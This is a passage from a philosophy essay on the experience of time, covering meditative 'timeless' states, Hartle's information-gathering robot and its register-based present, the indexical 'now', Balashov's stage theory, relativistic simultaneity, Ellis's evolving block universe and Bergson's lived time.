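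These results fit the view that time doesn't really pass, but they don't answer the contrast argument. The paper says there is no evidence that anyone lacks the experience of flow, and that researchers would need to find such people to test whether experience and belief vary together. Meditators who report timeless states are obvious candidates. Researchers could ask meditators about the two universes before and after a retreat, and compare the answers of those who had a timeless experience with the answers of those who didn't.

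### Recordings of pure presence

The neurologist Melanie Boly and her colleagues have recorded the brain activity of long-term meditators who say they can reach a state of vivid awareness with no thoughts, self or perceptions, called "pure presence" or "pure consciousness". The project's funder, Tiny Blue Dot, says in its description, *Establish That Human Consciousness Can Be Vividly Present*, that the team used 256 scalp electrodes during closed retreats. In both Zen and Vajrayana practitioners, fast "gamma" activity was lower in this state than during mind-wandering, watching a film or active thinking, especially towards the back of the head.

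In a study of 50 people, Hinterberger, Schmidt and colleagues had also linked a state of "thoughtless emptiness" to reduced activity (*Decreased electrophysiological activity represents the conscious state of emptiness in meditation*, 2014). By contrast, Braboszcz, Cahn and colleagues found more gamma activity in meditators than in other people (*Increased Gamma Brainwave Amplitude Compared to Control in Three Different Meditation Traditions*, 2017). These results needn't conflict, because Braboszcz and colleagues compared different people, while Boly's group compared different states in the same people.

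The recordings are stronger evidence for vivid consciousness with little brain activity than for consciousness without time. Boly's group defines pure presence by its lack of thoughts, self and perceptions, and the comparison conditions differ from it in all three respects. Comolatti and colleagues nevertheless cite it as an experience without temporal content.

If they are right about that, their own theory has a problem. Their model allows time to flow in silence, so low activity alone should not stop it. They would have to say that deep meditation changes the connections or excitability of the directed grids, or removes the grids from the main complex. Both are possible, but the recordings don't yet show either.

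### What timeless states would mean for the theories

A single clear case of consciousness with no temporal character would refute the view that time is essential to consciousness. Defenders of that view can say that some deeper sense of time remains in apparently timeless experiences, and one meditator did report "a timelessness while also being completely aware of the movement of time". Gładziejewski thinks it would be ad hoc to assume that everyone who doesn't mention such a sense still has it. Researchers can partly check whether they do, because one questionnaire for meditators has separate questions about passage and duration. If people reliably denied passage but reported duration, Singhal and colleagues would have to give up the claim that all experience has a direction in time, but they could still hold that all experience is extended in time.

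Windt has suggested that a bare experience of time might persist in dreamless sleep, which would be almost the opposite of pure presence. If both states exist, time can be absent from one minimal experience and make up nearly all of another. That would fit best with treating time as one content of experience among others. But Gładziejewski doubts that flow is an ordinary perceptual content, because it seems to be there whether people are watching something move or staring at a wall. He thinks it comes from the way the brain binds contents together.

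On Gładziejewski's predictive account, psychedelics and meditation may weaken the brain's model of the world so much that it no longer combines its estimates of past, present and future, and then nothing seems to fade into the past. If the sense of self depends on similar binding, this would also explain why it tends to disappear at the same time. The main difficulty, which Gładziejewski raises himself, is that a brain that can't combine successive moments shouldn't be able to perceive change. Arstila's and Prosser's accounts could help here, since on both the brain can signal motion at a single moment. But that would explain only how someone could see grass moving while time seemed to stand still. A meditator who could still follow a melody in that state would be much harder to explain.

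## Why experience seems centred on a now

Unlike Mayhew on mescaline, someone drinking coffee at two o'clock normally feels located at two o'clock. A theory of this centred now has three questions to answer:

- Why do people locate themselves at a time?
- Why are current events more salient than events of a moment ago?
- Why does one time seem privileged over all the others?

Someone can learn from an alarm clock that it is seven o'clock without anything becoming more vivid. Knowing the time also doesn't explain why seven o'clock seems more real than six.

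### Why agents need the word "now"

"Now" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who uses it, where or when. "I" refers to the speaker, "here" to the speaker's place and "now" to the time of speaking. Someone who says "The meeting starts now" at noon is right if the meeting starts at noon. B-theorists can therefore say what makes the sentence true without mentioning an objective present.

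Believing that a meeting starts now is different from believing that it starts at noon. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry described a professor who wants to be on time for a meeting and believes that it starts at noon. At noon he sits motionless in his office, then gets up because he has come to believe that the meeting starts *now*. He could have memorised the whole day's timetable, including when he would leave his office, without knowing that it was time to leave.

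This explains why an agent with plans has to locate itself in time, but it doesn't show that every agent needs a belief about the present. A frog that shoots out its tongue whenever it sees a fly acts at the right time without representing the time.

The A-theorist Arthur Prior thought that indexical beliefs reveal something B-theorists leave out. He concluded that a patient who leaves the dentist and says "Thank goodness that's over" is glad about something that no date can express. She isn't glad that the appointment ends at three on Friday, because she knew that beforehand and it was no comfort. She is hardly glad that it ends before her remark, either.

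B-theorists can answer that she can correctly believe "it's over" only after the appointment, but what makes the belief true is just that the appointment ended before she formed it. Her relief makes sense because dread helps animals avoid or prepare for pain, and there is nothing to prepare for once the pain has ended. I find this a good explanation of relief, and it doesn't need an objective present.

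Bourne (2006), in *A Future for Presentism*, quotes Mellor's observation that people are bound to be right whenever they judge their own experience to be present. The indexical account also explains this, since we should expect such judgements to be true if "present" just means "at the time of this judgement".

### A robot with a present

*The Physics of 'Now'* (Hartle, 2005) describes how a machine could have a present. Hartle's robot is a simple IGUS, the kind of information-gathering system that Gruber and colleagues later adapted. It stores pictures of its surroundings in a row of registers, P0 to P3. At regular intervals, it erases the picture in P3, moves the others along by one and puts a new picture in P0.

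Suppose that the robot faces a stack of cards, and that the top card changes at each tick from a to b to c and so on:

| | P0 | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tick 4 | d | c | b | a |
| Tick 5 | e | d | c | b |
| Tick 6 | f | e | d | c |

Hartle suggests a tick of about a tenth of a second for human beings, so four registers would cover 0.4 seconds.

The robot carries out two computations. The one Hartle labels "unconscious" uses the stored pictures to update a schema, a simplified model of the surroundings that might include the paths of food and predators. The "conscious" one combines the schema with the picture in P0 to make predictions and choose what to do. The older pictures affect this second computation only through the schema. Hartle uses these labels because the computations resemble human ones, and leaves open whether the robot is conscious.

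The robot's present is whatever is in P0. At tick 5 that is card e, and at tick 6 it is card f. A complete description of the robot's life would include what P0 holds at every tick, and no tick would be special. So the robot has a now at every tick, and nothing has to move along the line like Mermin's glowing point.

Hartle's model also helps explain why people feel they are in the middle of perceived space but at one end of perceived time. Light reaches the robot from both left and right, but only after leaving its source, so all the robot's pictures show earlier events. Running the registers backwards would be impractical because erasing a record increases entropy, and the robot's surroundings would have to run backwards too. Hartle calculates that reversing things for a day would involve every molecule and photon within 20 billion kilometres.

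The model explains other features of felt time less well. Hartle identifies the flow of time with the movement of information into and out of P0. But the "conscious" computation never receives e and f together, so by James's argument this movement is a succession of contents, not an experience of succession. When the E flat sounded, a listener built like the robot would no longer hear the three Gs, which would only affect what she expected next.

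### Robots with other presents

Hartle describes three other designs that physics allows. At tick 6, with f, e, d and c in the registers, they would differ like this:

| Design | Pictures used directly in decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | f | the newest card is the present |
| Split screen | f and an older one, such as d | two times are equally immediate |
| Always behind | an older one, such as d | answers about the present are out of date |
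| No schema | f, e, d and c equally | every recorded moment is as vivid as the newest |

The always-behind robot would also have records of e and f, which are later than its "present", so Hartle says it would remember its own future or have premonitions of it. In an earlier paper, *Quantum Pasts and the Utility of History*, he imagined a device that attends equally to the present and to records from an hour ago.

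Hartle doubts that evolution would produce such creatures. A frog needs to know where a fly is and how fast it is moving, and knowing where the fly was ten seconds ago is little help. Even a short delay could matter. If the fly were moving at two metres per second, a frog two tenths of a second behind would aim 40 centimetres off.

But a frog could use a fly's old position to predict its current one, and all brains must do something like this because processing takes time. The frog also can't get the fly's speed from a single still picture. Hartle's argument is therefore better at explaining why animals use the newest information they have than why only the newest picture should be conscious.

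The always-behind robot also shows that the now is normally both the time an agent's information describes and the time at which it acts. The robot reports d when the top card is f. But it gives that answer at tick 6, because an agent can only act in the present, even when its information is old.

*An Experimental Information Gathering and Utilization Systems (IGUS) Robot* (2018) describes a virtual-reality apparatus that puts a person in the position of one of these robots. Gruber and colleagues report that when a split screen showed the present and the recent past side by side, viewers felt immersed in neither, so they let people switch between the two with a button. All participants agreed that seeing an event again was "just as real as the first time", and a few sometimes lost track of which scene was which.

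Gruber and colleagues conclude that the human present isn't unique. In a commentary on their paper, Wittmann (2023) replies that the participants saw the same event twice in succession, each time in a single present that moved on as usual. He is right. The experiment shows that a scene can look current when it is half a minute old, so vividness is a poor guide to when something happened, but it doesn't show that a person can have two presents.

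### Why the newest note stands out

A listener to the opening of Beethoven's Fifth still hears the Gs when the E flat sounds, but finds the E flat more salient. None of Hartle's robot designs quite matches this experience. In his ordinary robot the Gs would be gone by then, and in his no-schema robot all four notes would be equally vivid.

The simplest explanation is that the newest signal has had the least time to fade. Another is that attention favours new events because they are the most likely to need a response.

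Jenann Ismael's work suggests an explanation based on agency. In *Passage Flow and the Logic of Temporal Perspectives*, she compares experiencing time at different points in life to seeing an object from different places. At noon, a person remembers the morning and can still make decisions about the afternoon. The person's now lies between what they remember and what they can still decide, so a new event would stand out because it can affect what they are about to do.

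Comolatti and colleagues propose that agency has a physical basis in dense connections between the now end of a directed grid and areas that drive action. These connections would create many more causal relations between the now and the rest of the cause-effect structure. In IIT, salience depends on the number and irreducibility of distinctions and relations, so the now should be more salient than the then. Comolatti and colleagues add that faster senses might help align slower ones and place the now of perception just before the now of action.

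This is still a sketch, because Comolatti and colleagues didn't include action areas in their seven-unit model, and nobody has calculated how much difference the extra connections would make. The areas would also have to belong to the same complex as the grid, because under IIT, connections to units outside a complex add nothing to its experience. Tononi and Boly place the main complex mostly in the back and centre of the cortex, but much action planning happens further forward.

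Experimenters could partly separate these explanations. Suppose a listener hears a tone every 300 ms and has to press a key that matches either the newest tone or the one before it. A separate instruction tells her which of the two to listen to more closely. When the tones stop, she says which tone was most vivid.

| Explanation | What should make the previous tone more salient |
|---|---|
| Recency | neither instruction |
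| Attention | listening closely to it, whichever tone she responds to |
| Agency | having to respond to it, whichever tone she listens to |
| IIT | denser connections between its place in the grid and areas that drive action |

The separation wouldn't be perfect, because she can't respond to a tone without paying it some attention. IIT would also be hard to test this way, since the task might temporarily change the strength of connections.

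The experimenters should also flash a light and ask listeners which tone was sounding at that moment. If the previous tone became the most vivid but listeners still matched the flash to the newest one, salience would have shifted without the now shifting too. That would count against Comolatti and colleagues' use of the same wiring to explain both.

The agency account seems unlikely if it claims that the now is salient only when someone is ready to move, because people who are completely paralysed presumably still feel located in the present. Their experience doesn't rule out a weaker version that also counts mental actions, since they can still decide what to think about.

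### Why people seem to share one now

People usually assume that everyone shares the same "now", but not the same "here". If Anna is in the kitchen and Ben is in the garden, neither thinks that one of these places is the real "here". In *The Common Now*, Callender (2007) tries to explain this difference without appealing to an objective present.

Part of the explanation comes from Butterfield's *Seeing the present* (1984). Light travels so fast, and most of the things people care about change so slowly, that what someone sees is usually still true when they see it and when they have finished telling someone else. For example, if someone shouts to a person in the garden that the kettle is boiling, it is usually still boiling when that person hears.

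In 30 ms, about as long as an instant of experience, light travels about 9,000 km and sound about 10 metres. If a cup falls at one end of a ten-metre room, people at both ends see it fall at practically the same time, and the sound reaches the far end only about 30 ms late, so they have no reason to disagree about whether the cup has just fallen. This agreement starts to fail at greater distances. Someone 340 metres from a carpenter hears each hammer blow a second after seeing it.

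Hartle makes the conditions explicit. Two observers can agree about what is happening now if three things hold:

- what they are watching changes slowly compared with the time they take to perceive it
- they move slowly relative to each other, compared with the speed of light
- light passes between them in much less time than they take to perceive something

In his tenth of a second, light travels 30,000 km, more than twice the Earth's diameter, so people in the same town easily meet the last condition. A newscaster in a galactic empire would not meet it, so there would be no single answer to whether an event 60,000 light years away belongs in a programme called "The Galaxy Today".

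Hartle thinks people can share a now, but not a here, mainly because of the kind of paths they follow through spacetime. Friends can spend the morning in different places and meet for lunch, and each can go and see what the other's "here" was like. Nobody can leave their friends, visit another time and come back to compare. So people learn from experience that "here" depends on the speaker, but they rarely learn the same about "now".

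Callender adds that the brain also contributes to the sense of now, because people can perceive a sight and a sound as simultaneous when they aren't. *There's no such time as the present* (Motluk, 2001) reports an experiment by Jim Stone and colleagues in which 17 people each judged 1,000 pairs of a red light and a tone, up to a quarter of a second apart. The timing that seemed simultaneous varied from person to person. These differences are much shorter than the time it takes to say a sentence, so people won't notice them in conversation.

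In the talk abstract *The Subjectivity of the Present*, Callender argues that a mechanism for combining signals in the brain explains these results better than a response to a global present does. An A-theorist could reply that inaccurate clocks don't show that there is no correct time. That is true, but if people's sense of simultaneity depends on their own brains, their agreement about the now is weak evidence that they are all detecting the same objective present.

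### Friday's pain and Saturday's massage

Of all the experiences in a person's life, only the current ones seem to be really going on. Even if everyone agrees that it is Saturday, Saturday still seems to have something that Friday lacks. A-theorists can explain this by saying that only one time is objectively present. Paul describes one such view, in which a basic property of "nowness" gives present events their special feel.

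Balashov (2015), in *Experiencing the present*, poses a puzzle for many B-theorists. He imagines having terrible back pain on Friday night and enjoying a massage on Saturday. In the block universe, the pain is as real as the pleasure. Many B-theorists also think that people endure, so he is wholly present on both days and related to both experiences in the same way. They must then explain why he is having the pleasure rather than the pain.

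Balashov has a pain on Friday and a pleasure on Saturday, and he wants to know why he has Saturday's point of view rather than Friday's. He isn't asking why he never has both experiences at once, since no time contains both. Nor would "because the massage worked" answer his question, because that explains why Saturday is pleasant for someone already looking at things from Saturday.

In *Experience and the passage of time*, Skow (2011) rejects three arguments that infer from experience that time really passes. Balashov applies Skow's answer to his own case, in which he has pain on Friday and pleasure on Saturday. On that answer, he is having pleasure because it occurs on Saturday, which is when he is lying on the table and wondering about it. Balashov objects that he could also have wondered about his pain on Friday, and the same reasoning would then explain why he was in pain. Skow replied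 that *this* wondering occurs only on Saturday. Balashov answers that Friday's wondering occurs only on Friday, and that he still wants to know why this one is occurring and that one isn't.

On the B-theory, both experiences are occurring, each at its own time. If "is occurring" means "is occurring now", the indexical answer applies again. If it means something more, Balashov has to explain what that is without assuming that one of the times is privileged.

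His best response is that the block universe theory should explain how things seem to people, but doesn't explain why only Saturday seems to be going on. It does seem to explain this, because it implies that on Friday he believes only Friday's experience is going on, and that on Saturday he believes the same about Saturday's. These are the only beliefs to explain, since he has no further belief, held at no particular time, that picks out Saturday.

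### A subject for every time

Balashov's solution is to give each time a different subject. On the stage theory of persistence, a person is a brief stage, connected to other stages before and after. The Friday stage is in pain, the Saturday stage is enjoying the massage, and neither is aware of having the other's experience. Each believes its own time is the only one going on, and no single enduring person has to exist at both times.

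Balashov, in his 2023 commentary on Gruber and colleagues, thinks a life is divided among times in much the same way as a person is divided in Derek Parfit's thought experiments about people who split in two. Ed divides into Ted, who is happy, and Fred, who is sad. Each is continuous with Ed, but neither feels what the other feels.

The Saturday stage can still ask why it is the Saturday stage. Balashov could reply that "I" refers to whichever stage is asking, but he wouldn't accept this kind of answer from Skow. If it works for stages, it should also work for an enduring person who asks on Saturday. To avoid saying that the man on Friday was someone else, Balashov says that a person is all of their stages "severally but not jointly", and admits that this needs more work.

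The theory also has to fit with an account of the specious present. If the extensional model is right, a stage that lasted only an instant couldn't hear a tune, so stages would have to last as long as the experiences they are supposed to have.

### One spotlight or many

It isn't clear that A-theorists can do better. Presentists, who think that only the present exists, can say that Friday's pain no longer exists. Moving-spotlight theorists, who think that all times exist but only one is objectively present, can say that the pain hurts only while Friday is present.

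*The moving spotlights* (2019) argues that experience supports a theory with many spotlights as well as it supports a theory with one. If several times were lit, a person at any one of them would still be aware only of the experiences at that time. One version of the many-spotlight theory is consistent with the B-theory, so the vividness of the present can't be a reason to prefer a single spotlight.

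The spotlight theorist also has to say whether the man on Friday is still in pain. If he is, his belief that Friday is present is false, and the man on the massage table can't be sure that he isn't making the same mistake. This conflicts with Mellor's point that people can't be wrong about whether their own experience is present. If the man on Friday no longer feels anything, the man on the massage table can be sure that his own experience is present, but then the past is full of people who talk and wince without experiencing anything.

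A similar puzzle arises about persons. Only one person's experiences seem directly present to me, and everyone else can say the same. If we need a privileged time to explain why I am having these experiences and not last Friday's, we seem to need a privileged person to explain why I am having them and not my neighbour's. Conitzer (2020) accepts the parallel and argues that A-theorists should believe in both. Caspar Hare already defends the view that one individual's experiences are present in a way that other people's are not.

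Most people will want to reverse this argument and conclude that, since "I" doesn't need a metaphysically privileged person, "now" shouldn't need a privileged time. An A-theorist can reply that nobody turns into their neighbour, whereas it was Friday and now it is Saturday. But that reply appeals to the passage of time, and the salience of Saturday's experiences adds nothing to it.

Skow and Mellor think the indexical answer leaves metaphysics nothing to explain about the centred now. Callender denies that there is any "experience of the present" in the metaphysicians' sense. In *The Now Illusion*, the abstract of another talk, he sides with Carnap, who thought psychology could explain the experience that troubled Einstein. Balashov thinks metaphysics does have something left to explain, but he agrees with them that no time is objectively privileged. He thinks the mistake is that people conceive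 of themselves as one subject who is wholly there on both Friday and Saturday.

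## Whether physics needs a real passage of time

Physics could still turn out to need an objective present, even if experience does not single one out. Buonomano and Rovelli contrast how their fields treat time. For a neuroscientist, time always points towards the future, the past no longer exists and the future is open. For a theoretical physicist, there is no universal present, and the past differs from the future only statistically. Gruber and colleagues call this mismatch the "two times problem".

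Buonomano and Rovelli propose that physicists should discover the general structure of time and which of its features matter at the scale of living things, while neuroscientists should explain memory, the special role of the present and why time seems to flow. But the two men disagree about the structure of time. According to Dainton's 2023 commentary on Gruber and colleagues, Rovelli leans towards the view that all times are equally real, while Buonomano prefers "local presentism", on which only the here and now exists. They agree that a visitor from the future would prove Buonomano wrong, since nobody can arrive from a time that doesn't exist.

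One of Buonomano's reasons is biological. He believes the feeling that time is dynamic would have no survival value if it were an illusion, which he thinks would be odd. But an inaccurate feeling can still be useful. In a 2023 commentary on Gruber and colleagues, Prosser also questions whether neuroscience has its own view of time. Biologists can write as if there were a single global present because the error is tiny at the scales they study. Prosser also finds the phrase "two times" confusing, since nobody who sees a curved banana as straight concludes that there is a second, straight banana in the brain.

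### How far two people's nows can differ

According to special relativity, people who move relative to each other disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. At everyday speeds, they disagree by

Δt = vΔx / c²

where v is their relative speed, Δx is the distance between the events along the direction of motion, and c is the speed of light. Suppose that two neurons 15 cm apart, on opposite sides of a seated person's brain, fire simultaneously by her reckoning. For someone walking past at 1.4 metres per second, one fires before the other by

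1.4 × 0.15 / (3 × 10⁸)² ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds

According to relativity, two observers passing each other at walking speed can disagree slightly about the relative timing of events in different parts of a brain. An experienced instant of 30 ms is about 10¹⁶ times longer than that disagreement, so neuroscientists can safely ignore relativity when they ask which brain events happen together.

The disagreement is small only because brains are small. It grows in proportion to distance:

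| Distance between the events | Disagreement between the walker and the seated person |
|---|---|
| across a brain (15 cm) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds |
| to the Sun | about 2 millionths of a second |
| to the nearest star after the Sun | about 0.6 seconds |
| to the Andromeda galaxy | about 4 days |

If the walker and the seated person each built a universal present by joining every place's now to its neighbour's, all the way to Andromeda, they would get different results, and special relativity gives no reason to prefer either.

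### Becoming without a universal present

In 1967, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used this disagreement to argue for the block universe. Suppose a woman has breakfast at eight and coffee at two, and a star explodes in Andromeda. Someone sitting with her at two counts the explosion as happening then. Someone who walked past her breakfast table towards Andromeda at only eight centimetres per second would count it as happening at eight. If whatever is simultaneous with something real is also real, her breakfast is as real as her coffee. The same reasoning applies to every other event, past or future.

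In *The layers that build up the notion of time* (2021), Rovelli rejects this argument because it treats "real now" as if it kept the same meaning from one observer to the next, which relativity gives us reason to doubt. His alternative, set out in *Neither Presentism nor Eternalism* (2019), is that becoming is real but "local and unoriented". Events happen in each place, but the universe as a whole doesn't move from one now to the next. Becoming also has no built-in direction, because the difference between past and future comes from entropy. A shared present exists only locally and approximately, much like the one Hartle describes.

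It isn't clear how this differs from the B-theory. *Eternalism and Perspectival Realism about the 'Now'* (2020) replies that eternalists, who think all times are equally real, don't need a universal present either and can accept that everyone has their own now. Thyssen (2025) distinguishes four degrees of becoming and argues that the block universe is compatible with weaker forms but not with the strongest. Rovelli's version seems to be one of the weaker forms. It isn't robust passage, and because it has no direction, it can't by itself explain why notes seem to slip into the past and never into the future.

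### A spacetime that grows

The cosmologist George Ellis defends a stronger kind of becoming. In his evolving block universe, the past and present exist, the future doesn't, and spacetime keeps growing at its future edge. *Space time and the passage of time* (2012) traces the basic idea to the philosopher C. D. Broad, who proposed it in 1923. Ellis (2014), in *The Evolving Block Universe and the Meshing Together of Times*, locates the edge as follows:

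1. Start at the beginning of the universe.
2. Follow the paths along which matter moves on average.
3. Measure the proper time along each path, which is the time a perfect clock would show if it travelled that way.
4. Join up all the points with the same reading. They form the present.

In the standard models of cosmology, this gives the familiar age of the universe, about 13.8 billion years. Ellis accepts that he is adding a preferred frame. His earlier paper, *Physics in the Real Universe*, hadn't tied the growth of spacetime to preferred surfaces. He argues that special relativity doesn't forbid such a frame, because it describes a flat spacetime that doesn't exist. The real universe contains matter everywhere, and the matter picks out preferred paths.

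This is a good answer to anyone who thinks relativity makes a universal present impossible. But matter picks out a whole family of surfaces, one for 13.8 billion years, another for 13.7 billion and so on, without making any of them the edge. A B-theorist can accept all of these surfaces without thinking that reality ends at one of them.

The surfaces can also put a cause and its effect in the same present. Gravity makes a clock at the Earth's centre run slightly slower than one on the ground, and since the Earth formed it would have fallen more than a year behind. If the surfaces followed matter at that scale, today's events on the ground would share a present with events at the centre more than a year from now. A signal at the speed of light could cover the distance in a fiftieth of a second, so one event in this "present" could cause another. Ellis admits that his surfaces can have such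 stretches, but thinks they can be handled mathematically. He also averages the motion of matter over astronomical distances, which would smooth out the effect of a planet. As he says himself, the present at the scale of daily life then need not coincide with the cosmic one, so even if the cosmic present is real, it may not be the now that people experience.

Ellis attributes this growth to a physical process, the collapse of the wave function. Before a measurement, quantum theory describes a system as a combination of possible outcomes, each with a probability. Afterwards there is one outcome, and nobody can work out the original combination from it. Ellis thinks collapse happens everywhere, with or without an observer, for example when light strikes a pigment molecule in the eye. He calls it the core of the local flow of time, because it turns an indefinite future into a definite past.

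Many physicists deny that collapse really happens. On the many-worlds interpretation, for instance, every possible outcome occurs. Even if collapse is real, it shows only that earlier events don't determine later ones. The result of tomorrow's coin toss could be unpredictable in principle and still be part of the block, just as yesterday's result is. The direction that collapse gives to time wouldn't amount to passage either.

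### Whether an illusion needs time to pass

Ellis (2022) also makes an argument that doesn't depend on cosmology. In *Physical Time and Human Time*, he objects to the claim by Gruber and colleagues that the dynamism people experience is illusory. He argues that brains need time to produce any experience, including a mistaken one, so if passage were an illusion, there would be "no substrate that will make any illusion of any kind possible".

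The last point is true, but block theorists deny only that time passes, not that it exists. Romero (2011), in *Philosophical problems of space-time theories*, treats a change as an ordered pair of states. Spacetime as a whole doesn't change, but the things in it do. Huggett (2014), in *Skeptical Notes on a Physics of Passage*, similarly thinks that change is just a system being in different states at different times.

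A simple motion detector, which Huggett describes in his 2023 commentary, shows why this is enough. Two light-sensitive cells lie side by side, and the signal from the first reaches a third cell after a delay. The third cell fires only if both signals arrive together. Suppose that the delay is 50 ms and that a patch of light takes 50 ms to move from the first cell to the second:

| Time | Patch of light | Third cell |
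|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | at the first cell | silent |
| 50 ms | at the second cell | fires |

This description of how the detector works is complete, and everything in it can exist in a block universe. The detector would still fire if the patch jumped instead of moving smoothly, so a block universe can contain illusions of motion too.

Ellis might reply that nothing really happens in a block because the whole table is there at once. But "at once" suggests a moment when all the rows exist together, and there is no such moment. Buonomano and Rovelli similarly say that calling spacetime static means imagining a second time in which it stays the same. Ellis also thinks that only an evolving block leaves room for agency, but Hartle's robot gathers information and acts on it in an ordinary block, and its action at each tick depends on its earlier computations.

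### Who is at the growing edge?

If spacetime can't stay the same without a second time dimension, it is hard to see how it can grow without one. Ellis says that the universe at an earlier stage is part of the universe at a later stage. But B-theorists agree that everything up to 1815 is part of everything up to 2026. In a 2023 commentary, Dorato asks whether an event's existing tenselessly in a block differs from its coming into being when it occurs.

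Causal set theory, an approach to quantum gravity, may offer a second kind of time. In one version, spacetime consists of separate points that come into existence one after another, and a number T counts them as they appear. Ordinary time could then pass relative to T. But the theory also implies that there is no physical fact about which of two points appeared first if neither could influence the other. Huggett concludes that the theory describes real passage only if relations in T are distinct from ordinary relations of earlier and later, even though the two never conflict. He leaves open whether they are distinct.

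The philosopher Trenton Merricks raised a different problem for the growing-block view in 2006. If the past exists, so do the people in it, and they believe as firmly as we do that they are at the edge of reality. A forty-year-old has lived for about 1.3 billion seconds and could have thought "this is the edge" in most of them. On the growing-block view, only the latest of those thoughts could still be right, and it seems no different from the others.

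In *Becoming, Duration, and the Evolving Block Universe*, the philosopher Nicolò Cangiotti answers that Ellis's model gives the edge a physical structure, because proper time and the motion of matter define it. I don't think this meets the objection. Someone in 1815 was also on a surface of equal proper time and could have calculated which one, but she couldn't have calculated whether anything lay beyond it.

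### Could a brain respond to passage?

If time robustly passes, an A-theorist can say that it seems to pass because it does. Prosser (2007) argues in *Could We Experience the Passage of Time?* that this explanation fails because passage couldn't cause or shape any experience.

A Philosophy Now review of his later book describes his example of a device with a lamp that is supposed to light up when the device detects the passage of time. A-theorists and B-theorists agree about which physical events occur and in what order. So if the lamp lights up in a world where time passes, it also lights up in a block universe with the same events, and we can't use it to find out which world we are in. If a person's experience depends on her brain, which is also a physical system, she can't detect passage any better than the device can.

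Prosser gives a second argument in a 2016 post on Oxford University Press's blog. When someone reads a word, a particular chain of causes connects that word to one element of her experience. The passage of time would affect the whole physical world in the same way, so nothing would make one element of experience, rather than another, an experience of passage.

In *Some thoughts on Experiencing Time*, Skow questions Prosser's claim that nothing could detect passage. An A-theorist might say that if time didn't pass, nothing would happen, so the lamp would never light up. This reply challenges the comparison between the two worlds, but if everything that happens requires passage, then passage can't explain why people feel time flow in ordinary life but report no such feeling in some meditative states. Time presumably passes in both cases, so the difference must come from something else, most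 likely the brain.

Ellis could answer that his kind of passage is physical, and that a device might detect wave function collapse. But a block universe could contain the same collapses, so detecting them would not show that spacetime was growing. An A-theorist could also deny that experience depends on the brain and say that the mind responds to passage directly. That would escape Prosser's argument, but it would require a dualism that few A-theorists would want to accept just to explain felt flow.

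Huggett's more general reason for doubt is that it would be an incredible coincidence if anyone could find evidence for new physics just by examining their own experience. Physicists normally find evidence against established theories through difficult measurements, such as those of Mercury's orbit. Huggett sides with the cognitive error theorists. His account of motion detectors explains how someone watching a moving object could mistake an ordinary perception for one of passage, but it is less help in explaining the flow that people report feeling in silence.

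### Bergson's lived time

Cangiotti accepts Ellis's physics but argues that it leaves something out. He draws on the philosopher Henri Bergson, who used *durée* to mean time as people live through it. Bergson thought that each moment of *durée* carries the past along with it, so dividing it into equal units destroys it, as cutting a melody into separate notes destroys the melody. Physicists represent time as a line because they can measure a line, and Bergson objected only when someone took the line for a complete description of time. In a debate in 1922, Einstein replied that the philosopher's time had no place in physics.

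Cangiotti puts *durée* at the end of a series:

cosmic proper time → proper time along a person's own path → brain time → *durée*

Brain time is the timing of the processes with which the brain keeps track of events. It speeds up and slows down relative to a clock, for example with attention and emotion, but neuroscientists can in principle measure it. *Durée* is what those same processes are like for the person who has them. Cangiotti argues that nobody could derive it from even a complete physical description. He calls this the ordinary explanatory gap between physical descriptions and experience, and says it is compatible with physicalism. The brain processes might be all that *durée* requires, even if we can't explain why they feel as they do.

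He gives Gruber and colleagues a similar reply. They may be able to explain why evolution favoured an illusion of continuity, but that doesn't explain what it is like to have one.

Cangiotti is right that a growing spacetime wouldn't close the gap between brain time and lived time, but his claim that no physical explanation ever could is much stronger. Supporters of integrated information theory would reject it, since they think an experience is identical to a causal structure. He also thinks Ellis's model has an advantage over a static block, because its future is undetermined and so people's sense of an open future corresponds to something real. But a listener who doesn't know the next note would feel that the future was open even if the note already existed. Any explanation of how brain time gives rise to lived time should work equally well in a static block.
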